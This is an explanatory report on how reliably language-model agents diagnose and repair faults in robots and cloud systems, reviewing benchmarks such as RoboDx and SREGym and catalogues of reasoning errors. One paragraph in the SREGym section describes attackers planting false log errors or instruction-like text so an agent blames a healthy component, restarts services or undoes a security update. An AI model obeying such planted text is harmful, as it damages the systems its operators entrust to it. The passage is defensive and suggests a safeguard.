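# How reliable are language-model diagnoses and repair plans when the environment is changing?

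## What are diagnosis and repair by language models, and what counts as a changing environment?

When a computer system, machine or robot stops working properly, someone has to diagnose the fault and repair it. Engineers have built programs to help with this since the 1980s. The newest use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads the failed system's records, names a likely cause, and proposes or carries out a repair.

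A *fault* is a defect, such as a wrong setting, a software bug or a worn part. A *failure* is the visible misbehaviour that a fault causes. *Diagnosis* means naming the fault or faults that caused a failure, not just detecting the failure. A *repair plan* is a set of steps, taken by a person or a program, intended to restore correct operation.

### A robot that drifts off its route

Imagine a warehouse robot that carries bins from the shelves to a packing station. It estimates its position by counting the turns of its wheels, and occasionally corrects the estimate by matching laser scans against a stored map. One morning the robot runs 30 centimetres to the left of its lane. Its left tyre has worn down, so the left wheel covers less ground per turn than the right. The robot therefore curves left while its wheel counts still indicate a straight line.

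A ceiling camera picks up the deviation and monitoring software raises an alarm. The alarm doesn't identify the cause, since it would look the same if someone had moved the shelves or knocked the laser scanner askew. A language-model agent then finds a run of log warnings that the laser scans fit the map badly, and concludes that the map is out of date. The warnings are genuine, but the drift caused the bad fit, so the diagnosis is wrong even though the detection was correct.

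Now suppose the agent compares the wheel counts with the camera's record of the robot's path and identifies the worn tyre as the cause. It plans to enter the smaller wheel diameter in the robot's settings, which is a reasonable stopgap until a mechanic changes the tyre. But the navigation program reads those settings only at start-up, so the plan has no effect unless it includes a restart. Even with a restart, the agent may send the new setting to robot 14 instead of robot 41, causing a healthy robot to drift too. If every command reaches the right robot, the final check can still be misleading. The agent may drive the robot empty for ten metres down an aisle, see that it holds its lane and record the fault as fixed, although the drift will return when a full load flattens the worn tyre.

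Suppose each of the five steps (detection, diagnosis, plan, execution, check) succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the previous step has succeeded. All five then succeed 0.9⁵ of the time, or about 59 per cent. This is only an approximate rate of successful repair, because a wrong diagnosis sometimes leads to a repair that works anyway. But diagnostic accuracy covers only one of the five steps, so it doesn't show whether the robot gets back in its lane.

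### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing put a third term, *error*, between fault and failure. The standard source, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines an error as an incorrect state inside the system, which may or may not reach a user. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a chain in which a fault becomes active and produces an error, the error propagates until it surfaces as a failure, and the failure of one component can cause a fault in the next. In the warehouse example, the worn tyre is the fault, the mistaken position estimate is the error, and the departure from the lane is the failure. The fault is still present when the robot is parked, but it has no noticeable effect.

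A system can fail even when none of its parts has broken. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell define a service failure in *Dependability and its Threats* as any departure from correct service, including one caused by a specification that describes the system's function badly. For example, if someone drew the robot's lane through a pillar, the defect is in the route, and inspecting the robot will not reveal it.

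Diagnosis means working back from symptoms to their cause, but one fault can produce several symptoms, and one symptom can have several possible causes. *Who Is Responsible?* (Wiedholz, Paintner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone whose camera fails. The software that merges sensor readings and the software that recognises objects both lose their input, so one fault sets off several alarms. When an object-recognition model's confidence drops, the cause is often a degraded sensor or a misalignment between sensors rather than a fault in the model. If the camera is at fault, an agent that treats the symptom as the fault will retune the model instead of restarting the camera.

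### What a language-model agent works with

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a program that connects the model to tools and runs it in a loop. At each step, the model outputs a tool request, and the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. AMD's *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* contrasts its agent with a chatbot that answers questions about logs. The agent can open files, run commands and query a database of measurements, and it takes such steps one after another until it reaches a conclusion an engineer can act on.

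In computer operations, the agent works mostly from logs (time-stamped records of events) and metrics (numbers sampled over time, such as memory use or the share of requests that fail). It may also read program code and the history of recent software releases. It can run commands to restart a service, change a setting or return the software to an earlier version.

Such an agent needs only a few tools. Kara, Mate and colleagues, in *Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems*, gave theirs five: read the current status, compute metrics, look up recent history, carry out a change, or skip the change. In their invented example, a navigation robot is heading north at full speed towards a nearby obstacle, with a clear path to the east. The agent reads the status, looks up the last two moves, finds that the robot has been getting closer to its goal, and decides to slow down and keep going north.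 The robot is still heading towards the obstacle, but the tool returns a message that the change executed successfully, which confirms only that the command went through.

For robots, the agent often uses a vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text. However, *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (Khan, Waheed and Moon, 2025) cautions that language models have no built-in understanding of measured quantities, sensor data or physical dynamics. A model may be able to state, from its training text, that worn tyres make vehicles pull to one side, but still fail to recognise the pattern in two columns of wheel counts.

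### Two ways the environment can change

An agent's knowledge comes from its training text, the manuals it can search, and the records of earlier incidents. A *deployment shift* is a difference between the system this knowledge describes and the one the agent must diagnose. For example, an online shop moves its orders to a new database, and the agent later investigates a slow checkout with instructions that still point to the old one. Or a warehouse operator fits its robots with a different laser scanner, whose typical faults appear nowhere in the repair records. In both cases the agent's knowledge is out of date before it starts work, even if nothing changes while it works.

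A *mid-task change* is a change in the world, the goal or the rules while the agent is working. For example, an agent reads that a server is running version 12 of a program. An engineer restores version 11 while the agent is still going through the logs, and the agent then applies a fix for version 12. In another case, a robot's planner picks a clear aisle as a detour, and a worker parks a pallet there before the robot arrives. Information is *stale* when, as in both examples, it was correct when the agent read it but has since stopped being true.

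High accuracy under fixed conditions is weak evidence about either kind of change. For example, if worn tyres cause 90 of every 100 drifts in a warehouse, an agent that always answers "worn tyre" scores 90 per cent. If the operator then switches to harder tyres, and worn tyres cause only 20 of every 100 drifts, the same agent scores 20 per cent. The original test would not have revealed this weakness. A fixed test also misses problems with mid-task change, because an agent that never looks twice loses no marks if the system stands still while the agent thinks. Skill at handling one kind of change does not carry over to the other. An agent that reasons carefully from how the parts work may cope with an unfamiliar scanner but still act on a ten-minute-old image. An agent that rereads everything before acting may still misinterpret the new scanner each time.

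### From device models to language models

Automated diagnosis began with explicit models of the device. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) presented the General Diagnostic Engine, which predicted a device's behaviour from the structure and function of its components and compared the prediction with what the device did. If a circuit should output 12 but outputs 10, at least one component that feeds that output must be faulty, and further discrepancies narrow the list. Reiter, in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, defined the task more generally as finding the components whose abnormal behaviour would explain the gap between observed and correct operation. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, considered simple, static devices a solved problem and saw the difficulty in changing devices, complex devices, and components that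 fail in ways the program has no hypothesis for. Later work on self-adaptive systems added repair. The usual design, which Wiedholz and colleagues credit to Kephart and Chess in 2003, is a loop that monitors a system, analyses whether it needs a change, plans the change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge. In robotics, most such loops have held one ready-made remedy for each symptom.

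Many older methods needed structured data, but language models can take in logs more or less as the system writes them, which removes some of the preparation. By 2023, researchers were training models on large collections of logs from computer systems. In robotics, Khan and colleagues list failure detection among the uses of PaLM-E, a 2023 model that combines language with images. In October 2024, Herrmann, Gopinath and colleagues published a test on real robot problems, *Diagnosing Robotics Systems Issues with Large Language Models*. They assembled 2,585 support tickets from ABB Robotics, a maker of industrial robots, for problems that service engineers had passed on unsolved. The tickets rarely stated a root cause, so the team had the language model GPT-4 extract one from the experts' later discussion. When ten ABB experts reviewed a sample, they accepted the extracted cause, outright or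 as a "maybe", in only 49 per cent of cases, and they were highly confident in their own answers just 32 per cent of the time. This suggests that the correct diagnosis of a real failure can be hard to establish. Fault injection avoids this problem because researchers put a known fault into a working system and check the diagnosis against it, but the faults they choose may be more clear-cut than those that arise by themselves.

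Kara and colleagues compared two ways of combining a language model with the older loop. A model that handles only the analysis and planning steps is easier to control and explain, while an agent that runs the whole loop is more flexible but less predictable.

### Where such agents work at the end of 2026

Computer operations are well ahead. Microsoft released its Azure SRE Agent to all customers in March 2026 and reported that it was running more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services, where they had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. Customers choose how much the agent may do, from recommending actions to taking them automatically within set limits. The incident count does not measure how often the agents found the fault, because a service can recover without anyone finding it.

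AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, followed on 31 March with its DevOps Agent, since renamed Ops Agent. The agent starts work when an alarm fires and uses measurements, code and release records. To make a repair, it proposes the exact operation, the target and the steps for undoing it. A person must approve the proposal before anything runs, and the agent then checks whether the problem has gone.

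AWS also reported that customers who tried the agent early saw 94 per cent accuracy on root causes, but it did not describe how diagnoses were judged correct. AWS's two accounts of one customer's problem give reason for caution because they name different root causes. In March, AWS wrote that the agent had traced a problem at Zenchef, a restaurant-software company, to a wrong access setting on a server. Its current product page describes the same hackathon and quotes the same manager saying the same thing, but gives the root cause as a new version of a program that could not handle an unfamiliar value in the database. At least one of these accounts is wrong or incomplete. Both give an investigation time of 20 to 30 minutes and a saving of roughly 75 per cent, so the speed figures don't help identify which.

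*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the team behind Kiro, AWS's coding assistant, uses an agent to investigate alarms. One alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when responses to users were stalling halfway. Within 14 minutes the agent had posted that the cause was either a software bug or capacity scaling, and an engineer read this and decided what to do. The agent spared the engineer most of the search, but its finding was not yet a diagnosis, strictly speaking, because the two causes call for different repairs. In another case, an alarm suggested that a model was short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to the servers that had handled it and found that 96.5 per cent came from just two isolated groups of servers, which led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another system. Reading makes up 96.9 per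 cent of the agent's tool calls.

The Kiro team stores what the agent learns, so that when an identical alarm fires, the agent starts from the last investigation. AWS's commercial agent likewise builds skills from past cases. This saves time as long as causes repeat, but after a deployment shift the same alarm may have a new cause, and the stored case would then mislead the agent. AWS's agent also continuously updates a map of the customer's system, which should help when the layout changes, but less when a familiar part starts to fail in a new way.

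Robotics companies mostly offer analysis after the event. In summer 2026 the software company Roboto released agents for robot recordings. Benji's *Roboto Agents*, written for the company, describes agents that check every new recording for failures, trace a failure into the robot's code and draft a fix. NVIDIA (2026) came closer to live operation on 4 November with a reference design for factories, open to early-access customers. In its example, a camera on a circuit-board line flags a defect, one agent inspects the board again, another sends a robot to take it for rework, and a third looks for the cause and writes a report recommending a correction. The factory chooses which of these decisions an operator must review. NVIDIA used its simulator, Isaac Sim, to demonstrate the agent that directs the robots.

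## How does an agent reason from symptoms to a cause, and where does it fail?

Diagnosis is largely elimination. The agent lists the possible causes and chooses a *probe*, which is a measurement or test meant to tell them apart. It works out each cause's *signature* under that probe, which is the result the probe would return if that cause were the true one. It then runs the probe and discards the causes whose signatures don't match the result.

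Suppose the warehouse robot's drift has three possible causes: a worn tyre, a knocked laser scanner, or shelves that someone has moved. The agent can compare the wheel counts with the ceiling camera's record. A worn tyre would make the two disagree. The other causes would not, because the wheels would still measure the path correctly and the error would enter through the laser correction. The agent can therefore tell from the comparison whether the tyre is to blame.

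### Elimination in a small circuit

A circuit from de Kleer and Williams illustrates the procedure. Multipliers M1 and M2 feed adder A1, and multipliers M2 and M3 feed adder A2. Each multiplier should output 6 and each adder 12, but A1 outputs 10 while A2 correctly outputs 12.

A fault in M1 or in A1 would explain this. A fault in M2 alone would not, because M2 also feeds A2, whose output would then be wrong too. M2 can be at fault only if M3 or A2 is also faulty and cancels the error. The best next probe is the output of M1, because it separates the two most likely causes. A reading of 6 would point to A1, and a reading of 4 would point to M1.

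If several faults can occur at once, there are many more possible causes. Each of the five components may be working or broken, which gives 32 combinations, and each additional component doubles that number.

De Kleer and Williams also assumed that a quantity keeps its measured value. That assumption fails if the system changes while the agent works. Their procedure never restores a discarded cause, so an outdated measurement can permanently rule out the true cause.

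### What a probe is worth

Real probes are often noisy, so elimination needs probabilities. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause after a probe has returned a result:

P(cause | result) = P(result | cause) × P(cause) ÷ P(result)

P(cause) is the probability of the cause before the probe. P(result | cause) is the probability of this result if that cause is the true one, which is the cause's signature written as a probability. P(result) is the sum of P(result | cause) × P(cause) over every cause on the list.

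Suppose the three causes of the drift are equally likely, and the camera comparison shows a disagreement 90 per cent of the time with a worn tyre and 10 per cent of the time without one. After a disagreement, the probability of a worn tyre rises from 33 per cent to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 82 per cent. If the comparison were never wrong, the probability would rise to 100 per cent, and Bayes' rule would simply eliminate the other two causes.

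The agent needs a measure of its uncertainty to choose between probes. The usual one is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum is over the possible causes and p is the probability of each. Entropy is 0 when one cause is certain, 1 bit when two causes are equally likely, and about 1.585 bits when three are. A probe's *expected information gain* is the entropy before the probe minus the average entropy after it.

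An error-free camera comparison shows whether the worn tyre is the cause. It has a one-in-three chance of leaving one possible cause (0 bits of entropy) and a two-in-three chance of leaving two (1 bit). The average remaining entropy is 0.667 bits, so the comparison provides 1.585 − 0.667 = 0.918 bits of information. Checking the logs for warnings that the laser scans fit the map badly provides no information, because all three causes produce those warnings and the entropy stays at 1.585 bits.

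These calculations are reliable only if the signatures are correct. If an agent wrongly believes that only moved shelves produce a bad fit, it will value the worthless log check at 0.918 bits, find the warnings and conclude that the map is out of date.

A deployment shift can make the starting probabilities wrong, as when the warehouse switches to harder tyres. It can also change the signatures or introduce a fault that is not on the list. If the true cause is not on the list, elimination may leave no cause or a wrong one that happens to fit.

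### The RoboDx benchmark

*ROBODX* (Dan, 2026) tested how well language models carry out this procedure on a simulated robot with two driven wheels. The benchmark starts with correct navigation software, and a generator then injects faults, each a small edit of one of 143 kinds. An edit might make the software mix up two coordinate systems, misread a timestamp, send a message to the wrong place or use a steering constant that is too low.

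The simulator drives the robot through 21 scenarios that the agent never sees. They differ in sensor noise, network delay and robot shape, and some cut the network link. In an ordinary scenario, the robot must reach its waypoints in order, to within 30 centimetres, and stay within half a metre of its route. A faulty program becomes a task only if it fails a hidden check and the correct program passes every scenario. A separate track uses the same scenarios to grade repairs, and a repair can pass every check and still leave a fault in the code.

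Dan analysed 94 tasks, 44 with one fault and 50 with two. A two-fault task can contain a *quiet fault*, which causes no failure unless the other fault is also present.

In the diagnosis track, the agent can't see the code, because it could find a one-line edit by reading it. It receives a description of the robot, the result of one mission and a list of candidate causes. The list includes single faults, combinations of two, hardware problems such as undersized wheels, and the possibility that nothing is wrong. The agent has 12 units to use on probes. A status report takes 1 unit, a mission under special conditions takes 2, and a drive on a test bench takes 3. The simulator always returns the same result for the same fault, rounded to two significant figures, and the agent is told in its prompt that even a small difference is real. The agent must name exactly the right cause, and gets no credit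 for finding only one of two faults.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the cause on 32 of the 44 single-fault tasks but named both faults on only 10 of the 50 two-fault tasks. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 scored 34 on the single-fault tasks and 2 on the two-fault tasks, and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 10 and 0. Opus's most common mistake on the two-fault tasks was naming only one fault, which it did 16 times. It named neither fault 14 times, and on 7 tasks it named both but added another cause.

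Dan compared the models with two simple programs that had every cause's true signature. One always bought the probe with the highest expected information gain per unit of cost. It was right on all 94 tasks and spent 12 per cent of its budget on average, while Opus spent 79 per cent. The other bought probes at random and discarded every cause whose signature did not match. It solved 47 of the 50 two-fault tasks, so even random probes usually gave enough information to identify both faults. It solved only 22 of the single-fault tasks, fewer than Opus, because in those tasks the first mission more often left several causes possible and the choice of probe mattered more.

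### How one run went wrong

Dan describes in detail one run on a two-fault task from an earlier set. The first fault lowers the heading gain from 2.0 to 0.2. This gain controls how hard the robot steers back towards its route. With this fault alone, the robot turns sluggishly and fails 6 of the 21 scenarios.

The other fault removes a speed cap. The correct program caps the requested speed at the robot's maximum, then reduces it while the robot points away from its target. Suppose the program requests 2 metres per second, the maximum is 0.6, and the program halves the speed because of the robot's direction. With the cap, the robot takes the turn at 0.3. Without it, the program halves 2 to 1, and a later line of code lowers that to 0.6, so the robot takes the turn at full speed. This fault alone does no harm, because a robot with the correct heading gain turns quickly enough to handle the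 extra speed. When both faults are present, the robot swings wide and fails 16 scenarios.

Opus spent its full budget on seven probes. It first cut the robot's network link, saw the robot stop, and judged a fault in the safety stop unlikely. After a test-bench drive, it judged a fault in the motion estimate unlikely too. The third probe, a check of the command stream, ruled nothing out. The fourth sent the robot down a long straight, where it reached a top speed of 0.6 metres per second. Opus reasoned that this was "the rated limit and not above it" and ruled out a missing speed cap.

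But the top speed would have been 0.6 with or without the cap, because the later line of code limits it anyway. The probe therefore could not show whether the cap was missing. Opus's reasoning was valid, since if a missing cap made the robot exceed its limit, a robot within its limit would have its cap. Its mistake was to predict that a missing cap would make the robot exceed its limit.

The fifth probe ran the mission in rotated coordinates. The robot circled nearly four times and never finished, which Opus took as a sign of low heading gain. Opus used the rest of the budget on two status reports, then answered with a confidence of 0.5 that low gain was the only fault. But with low gain alone, the robot would have completed the fifth probe's mission, so Opus had already seen evidence against its answer.

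The correct diagnosis required no probes. The robot took 22 seconds in the mission that Opus received at the start, but it would have taken 20 with low gain alone. Of the causes on the list, only the true pair had a signature that matched this first result.

### Where the failure lies

In 46 of Opus's 52 wrong answers across the 94 tasks, the probes it had run were already enough to identify the true cause. In 37 of the 52, its answer contradicted something it had observed. Some contradictions were blatant, such as naming a fault that would have let the robot finish a mission that Opus had seen the robot fail. Others were numerical differences.

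More measurements helped only a little. When Dan gave Opus the results of every available probe, its accuracy rose from 45 to 54 per cent.

In another experiment, four models did not choose probes. They received the same results from the faulty robot, which were enough to identify the cause, and results from a healthy robot for comparison. They also received the true signature of every cause in one version, and signatures they had predicted before seeing any results in another.

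| Model | Results alone | With own predicted signatures | With true signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 40 | 94 |
| GPT 6.1 | 36 | 39 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 28 | 93 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27 | 30 | 89 |

*Correct diagnoses out of 94 tasks, from Dan.*

The scores in the last column show that the models can match results to causes when they know what each cause would produce. With the true signatures, they named both faults on 48 to 50 of the 50 two-fault tasks, compared with at most 5 from the results alone and at most 7 with their own predictions. The scores don't show great diagnostic skill, though, because the true signatures reduce the task to finding the matching entry in a table, and a plain text comparison gets all 94 tasks right.

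Only 14 to 18 per cent of the models' own predictions matched the simulator on every point, even with a 10 per cent margin on numbers. An agent that strictly applied these predictions would have discarded the true cause on at least 92 of the 94 tasks. Elimination depends on accurate signatures, so it did not help to make the models work through the list and mark each cause as consistent or inconsistent with the results. They scored between 28 and 35.

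The models did better at predicting broad outcomes, such as whether the robot would finish its mission, getting 62 to 71 per cent right. However, broad outcomes alone identify the true cause on only 19 tasks. Most of the others depend on numerical differences, such as 20 versus 22 seconds. Dan acknowledges that the robot's description may not contain enough information to calculate those numbers. A human engineer without a simulator might also fail. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that agents need a simulator than that they reason badly.

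Dan kept the probe budget the same but gave Opus a tool that returned the signature of any cause under any probe. With this tool, Opus was right on all 94 tasks, including those it had previously missed.

A warehouse operator could not expect the same result, because RoboDx uses the same program as both the simulator and the robot, which makes the signatures exact. A simulator of a real robot will be slightly wrong, and the error will grow after someone changes the tyres or the load. When Dan allowed a 10 per cent difference in numbers, matching against the true signatures identified the cause on 77 tasks instead of 94. An out-of-date simulator could do more harm, because it could lead an agent to confidently rule out the true cause.

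Training might improve the models' own predictions. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested a model that learned to simulate the outcomes of biology experiments and used expected information gain to choose the next experiment. It needed roughly 30 to 40 per cent fewer experiments than random choice to reach the same level of belief in the right conclusion. But it only had to predict whether an experiment would support a hypothesis, which is easier than predicting how many seconds a robot would take.

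Such training may not carry over to new problems. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained language models on the behaviour of a program that asks the most informative question and updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. The models showed no comparable improvement on a type of puzzle left out of the training. Such training may also fail to help agents diagnose systems unlike those they trained on.

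### How far the RoboDx results reach

Dan points out that the conclusions are limited because the agent chooses from a closed list that always includes the true cause. In this respect RoboDx is easier than real diagnosis, where nobody supplies such a list and the agent may never think of the right cause.

Second, the prompt never mentions that a cause may consist of two faults. The list does contain pairs, but a model may still be biased toward single-fault answers, as technicians often are. This bias may explain some of the low scores on two-fault tasks. It can't be very strong, since the same models named both faults on nearly every task when they had the true signatures. But it could still affect the answer when the evidence is unclear, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

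The scores are also somewhat uncertain because each model made one attempt per task. On an earlier set of 28 tasks, Opus made three attempts at each, and on 4 of them it was right on some attempts and wrong on others.

### Errors in the reasoning itself

RoboDx compares an agent's answers with its evidence, but doesn't classify the reasoning that connects them. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) classifies models' reasoning about faults in cloud software. The researchers used two applications built from microservices, small programs that call one another over a network. When one microservice fails, those that depend on it often trigger alerts too. In each case the researchers gave a language model the alerts from a single fault they had introduced, along with a map of the system or tools for exploring it. The model had to rank the three most likely causes.

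The team tested six models over 48,000 runs. They read a sample of the reasoning records and drew up a list of 16 errors:

| Error | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert or log entry that does not exist |
| Misread metric | Takes a fall in a measurement for a rise, or mistakes what it measures |
| Confused provenance | Blames the component that reported the problem |
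| Temporal misordering | Names a cause that came after its supposed effect |
| Spurious causation | Links events that have no known connection |
| Unjustified specificity | Blames one copy of a service when the evidence does not single it out |
| Arbitrary evidence selection | Pursues some alerts over others for no good reason |
| Insufficient evidence | Draws a conclusion from real but weak evidence |
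| Failure to update | Keeps a claim that later results contradict |
| Role confusion | Imagines a tool's output and treats it as real |
| Excessive speculation | Theorises at length instead of checking |
| Repetition | Goes over the same plan without making progress |
| Anchoring | Settles on one cause early and neglects the alternatives |
| Invalid inference | Commits a logical fallacy, such as generalising from one case |
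| Internal contradiction | Makes statements that cannot both be true |
| Arithmetic error | Miscalculates a number that affects the diagnosis |

*The catalogue of Riddell and colleagues, with descriptions paraphrased.*

Riddell and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5, check 3,073 records for these errors. Four errors were most clearly associated with wrong answers: anchoring, repetition, arbitrary evidence selection and failure to update. When one of these was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower, and at least 45 per cent lower in relative terms.

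That doesn't prove that the errors caused the wrong answers, since a hard case could produce both. GPT-5's instructions also refer to the true cause as context, so it may have had information about which answers were wrong when it labelled the reasoning. Two of the researchers checked 30 labelled records and agreement was high, but this doesn't rule out bias. The tested models were openly available, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and much weaker than those in RoboDx.

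Two of the catalogued errors match what happened in RoboDx. Opus used the long straight to rule out the missing cap, which is a case of insufficient evidence. That category, as Riddell and colleagues define it, includes evidence that can't distinguish between causes. The 37 answers that contradicted Opus's own observations resemble failure to update. Asking the model to reconsider, the usual remedy, may not work here. If a model doesn't predict that the robot would finish with low gain alone, it won't identify an unfinished mission as a contradiction.

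Anchoring is harder to judge, because an agent that names only one of two faults may have fixed on it too early or may have assumed there was only one to find. In the run described above, Opus considered several causes before it answered, so the run doesn't fit the catalogue's definition of anchoring, which requires neglecting the alternatives. RoboDx provides no evidence on the more erratic errors, such as imagined tool outputs and endless repetition. In the cloud study, procedural errors of this kind were much more common in some models than in others.

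### When the agent must also find the evidence

RoboDx gives the agent a short list of probes to choose from. In a cloud system, the agent must search through many logs and measurements, and it can fail before it finds the evidence it needs. *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* (2026) examined 100 wrong diagnoses by a single model with basic tools. In 57, the model stopped before it reached the true cause. In 35, its answer included the true cause but ranked another above it. In the other 8, it found clear evidence of the true cause but left it out of the answer. Most of these failures came from ending the search too early, whereas Opus's failures in RoboDx usually came from misjudging sufficient evidence.

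An agent can also create misleading evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tests whether a service is reachable but uses the wrong port, the number that identifies a program on a server. The agent treats the failed connection as a symptom, but the connection would have failed even if the service were healthy, so the probe gave no evidence about the fault. Opus made a similar mistake on the long straight when it did not consider what the probe would show under the other hypothesis.

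Newer models make similar errors. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 diagnoses, most by a Qwen model from February 2026 and the rest by Claude Sonnet 4.6. They traced the wrong answers to evidence the agent omitted or misread, and to unsupported reasoning. In one case, the agent reached the faulty service after about 40 steps but never looked at the service's measurements. It then returned to the service that showed the symptom and blamed that instead.

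Lu and colleagues built two safeguards against these errors, one to keep the agent's claims tied to evidence and one to verify its diagnosis. The share of cases in which the agent named the right service rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across the configurations they tested. They also found that the mix of errors depended more on the agent program than on the language model inside it, so replacing the model may leave many of the errors in place.

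## How accurate are diagnoses of computer systems when faults or deployments are new?

The best measurements of how often agents diagnose correctly come from cloud systems. Researchers can inject faults into a working copy of an online service, let an agent investigate with the tools that operators use, then reset the copy and repeat the test hundreds of times. Tests on real robots are harder to repeat because robots take longer to reset and can break.

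A deployment shift may involve an unusual fault, such as a disk that fails only occasionally, or an ordinary fault in an unfamiliar system, where the agent can't tell which oddities are normal.

### Ninety faults in running systems

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 test problems in site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping online services running. Each problem uses a live system that runs one or more applications, such as a hotel-booking site or a social network, on Kubernetes, software for running programs across a group of servers. Scripts generate customer traffic. The injected faults include wrong settings, buggy code, overloads, operating-system errors and failing disks.

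The agent can run commands and read the system's telemetry, meaning its logs, metrics and traces (records of each request's path through the services). It has 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis and then try to repair the system. A language model marks the diagnosis using a nine-question checklist, and its verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled answers.

Most earlier benchmarks injected one fault into an otherwise quiet system. SREGym can add *noise*, meaning brief disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a program restarting or a few lost network packets. In the noisy runs, two disturbances began every five minutes and each lasted two minutes.

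The team tested two general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and one research agent designed for this work, Stratus. Each combination of agent and model attempted every problem three times without noise and three times with it, for a total of 2,160 runs.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis, no noise | Diagnosis, noise | Diagnosis and repair, no noise | Diagnosis and repair, noise |
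|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 | 62.6 | 60.7 | 53.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 53.3 | 45.9 |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 | 51.5 | 54.8 | 39.6 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 27.4 | 26.7 |

*Percentage of runs that succeeded, from Clark and colleagues. The last two columns count runs in which both the diagnosis and the repair were correct.*

Noise lowered diagnostic accuracy for every combination, by about ten percentage points for three of them. Judging from the run records, this happened because the agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the cause, and sometimes that anomaly was noise. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating.

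Permanent oddities can mislead an agent in the same way. In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Stratus and Claude Code did not inspect the front end in any run. Stratus blamed another component with a low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the software that records traces. In another problem, a database had the wrong password, and the program that relied on it kept crashing. Agents often blamed a lack of memory. However, a basic network connection to the database succeeded while the program's own connection failed, which fits a password problem much better. In one run, the agent mentioned the password several times as a possible cause but still settled on memory. Riddell and colleagues would class this as anchoring.

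SREGym's noise is random and soon disappears, so it doesn't test how an agent handles deliberate deception, which is harder. Logs often contain text that outsiders control, such as search terms that visitors type into a website. An attacker could use this text to plant false errors that point to a healthy component, or to insert words that the agent might mistake for instructions. An agent that accepts the first plausible anomaly could blame the wrong part. If it can also make repairs, it might restart a healthy service or undo a security update while the real intrusion continues. A basic precaution is to treat log text as unconfirmed until it agrees with a measurement that outsiders can't alter.

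### Familiar faults in new places, and new kinds of failure

Clark and colleagues took 34 of their 90 problems from two older benchmarks. Another 43 involved similar faults in other applications and components. The remaining 13 contained failures that the older benchmarks lacked, such as hardware faults and failures with several interacting causes.

| Agent and model | Older problems (34) | Similar faults elsewhere (43) | New kinds of failure (13) |
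|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8 / 52.0 | 70.5 / 56.6 | 28.2 / 48.7 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8 / 51.0 | 61.2 / 50.4 | 15.4 / 17.9 |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 / 45.1 | 58.9 / 44.2 | 17.9 / 10.3 |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5 / 27.5 | 32.6 / 30.2 | 10.3 / 12.8 |

*Percentage of runs with a correct diagnosis and repair, without noise / with noise, from Clark and colleagues.*

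Moving a familiar fault to a different application hardly hurt the agents' performance. Without noise, Claude Code and Codex did better on the second group than on the first. This makes it unlikely that the agents did well on the older problems only because the solutions were in their training text. But the change in deployment was mild, because all the applications run on Kubernetes and several are open-source demonstrations that researchers have used for years.

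New kinds of failure were much harder to diagnose and repair. Without noise, the rate of success at both tasks together fell from 60.8 to 28.2 per cent for Claude Code and from 57.8 to 15.4 per cent for Codex. The rate for diagnosis alone fell from 74.5 to 38.5 per cent for Claude Code and from 76.5 to 25.6 per cent for Codex. It isn't clear how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity, because a failure with two interacting causes would be difficult for most engineers too.

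The size of the drop is also uncertain, because 13 new failures with three runs each give only 39 runs. Claude Code succeeded in 11 of them without noise and 19 with noise. Noise should not help, so the difference is probably due to chance. With noise, Claude Code scored almost as well on the new failures (48.7 per cent) as on the older problems (52.0 per cent). The drop is better established for Codex and for Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which both scored more than 30 points lower on the new failures, with or without noise.

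### A failing disk and a retry storm

In one of the new problems, a faulty disk occasionally returns an error when a program reads a file. The databases on that server crash with the message "input/output error", and the services that depend on them start to fail. Stratus, Claude Code and Codex each made three attempts without noise. None of the nine diagnoses met more than two of the nine points on the checklist, and none identified the type of fault. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy user traffic or an application that handled errors badly. They never suggested checking the disk, a standard step for an engineer who saw that message.

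Other problems involve *metastable failures*, in which a brief disturbance pushes a system into a bad state that persists after the disturbance ends. In one example, the hotel-booking site handles 3,000 requests per second, and each service is configured to wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and to retry up to 30 times. This works while replies are fast. Then a short burst of processor load slows replies past 50 milliseconds, so the services resend their requests. The extra requests slow replies further and cause more retries. After the burst ends, the retries alone keep the site overloaded.

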